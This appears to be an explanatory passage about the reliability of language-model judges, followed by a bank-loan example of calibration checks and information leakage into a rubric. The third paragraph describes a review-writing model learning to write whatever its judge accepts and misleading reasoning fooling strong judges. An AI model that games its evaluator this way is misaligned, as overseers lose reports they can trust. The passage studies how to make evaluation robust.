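Judges that share a fault can pass many of these checks together. *QEDBENCH* (2026) describes an algebra problem that asked for proof of a false statement. Human graders gave the invented proofs 0, while nearly every leading judging model gave them about 0.9 out of 1. A panel of those models would have looked very reliable because its members agreed with each other.

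Judges that work in different ways are less likely to fail on the same problems. *Theoria* (2026) compares a step-by-step checker with two judges that read each argument as a whole. At least one of the three made a mistake on 15 problems, but all three were wrong on only two. When the judges disagree, someone still has to decide which is right. Planted errors are especially useful here because the right verdict doesn't depend on any judge's opinion.

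A judge trained on planted errors may learn to spot the kind of numbers that editors insert without learning to check arithmetic, so later tests need to include kinds of error it hasn't seen. The model that writes the reviews can also learn to write what the judge accepts, so a judge that passed earlier tests may fail as the reviews become more persuasive. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that fluent reasoning easily swayed weak judges, and that well-written but misleading reasoning could fool strong ones.

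Suppose the bank expects 5% of the borrowers behind its highest-scoring reviews to miss a payment in the first year. Among 500 such loans, the standard error is about one percentage point, so the bank could investigate a figure above 8% or below 2%. The lower limit matters because a wave of payment holidays would make the record look too good. Officers would respond to a figure outside this range by reading the files, not by dropping whichever review items don't match the repayment record. Even if the figure stays within the range, the loans may not have been good for the borrowers.

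The alarm also passes much less information from repayments to the rubric than choosing items does. Each check has three possible results (too high, too low or neither), so it can carry at most about 1.6 bits, compared with 32 bits for choosing 12 items from 40. But if the bank revises its rubric after every quarterly check until the alarm stops, the total could reach nearly 32 bits in five years.
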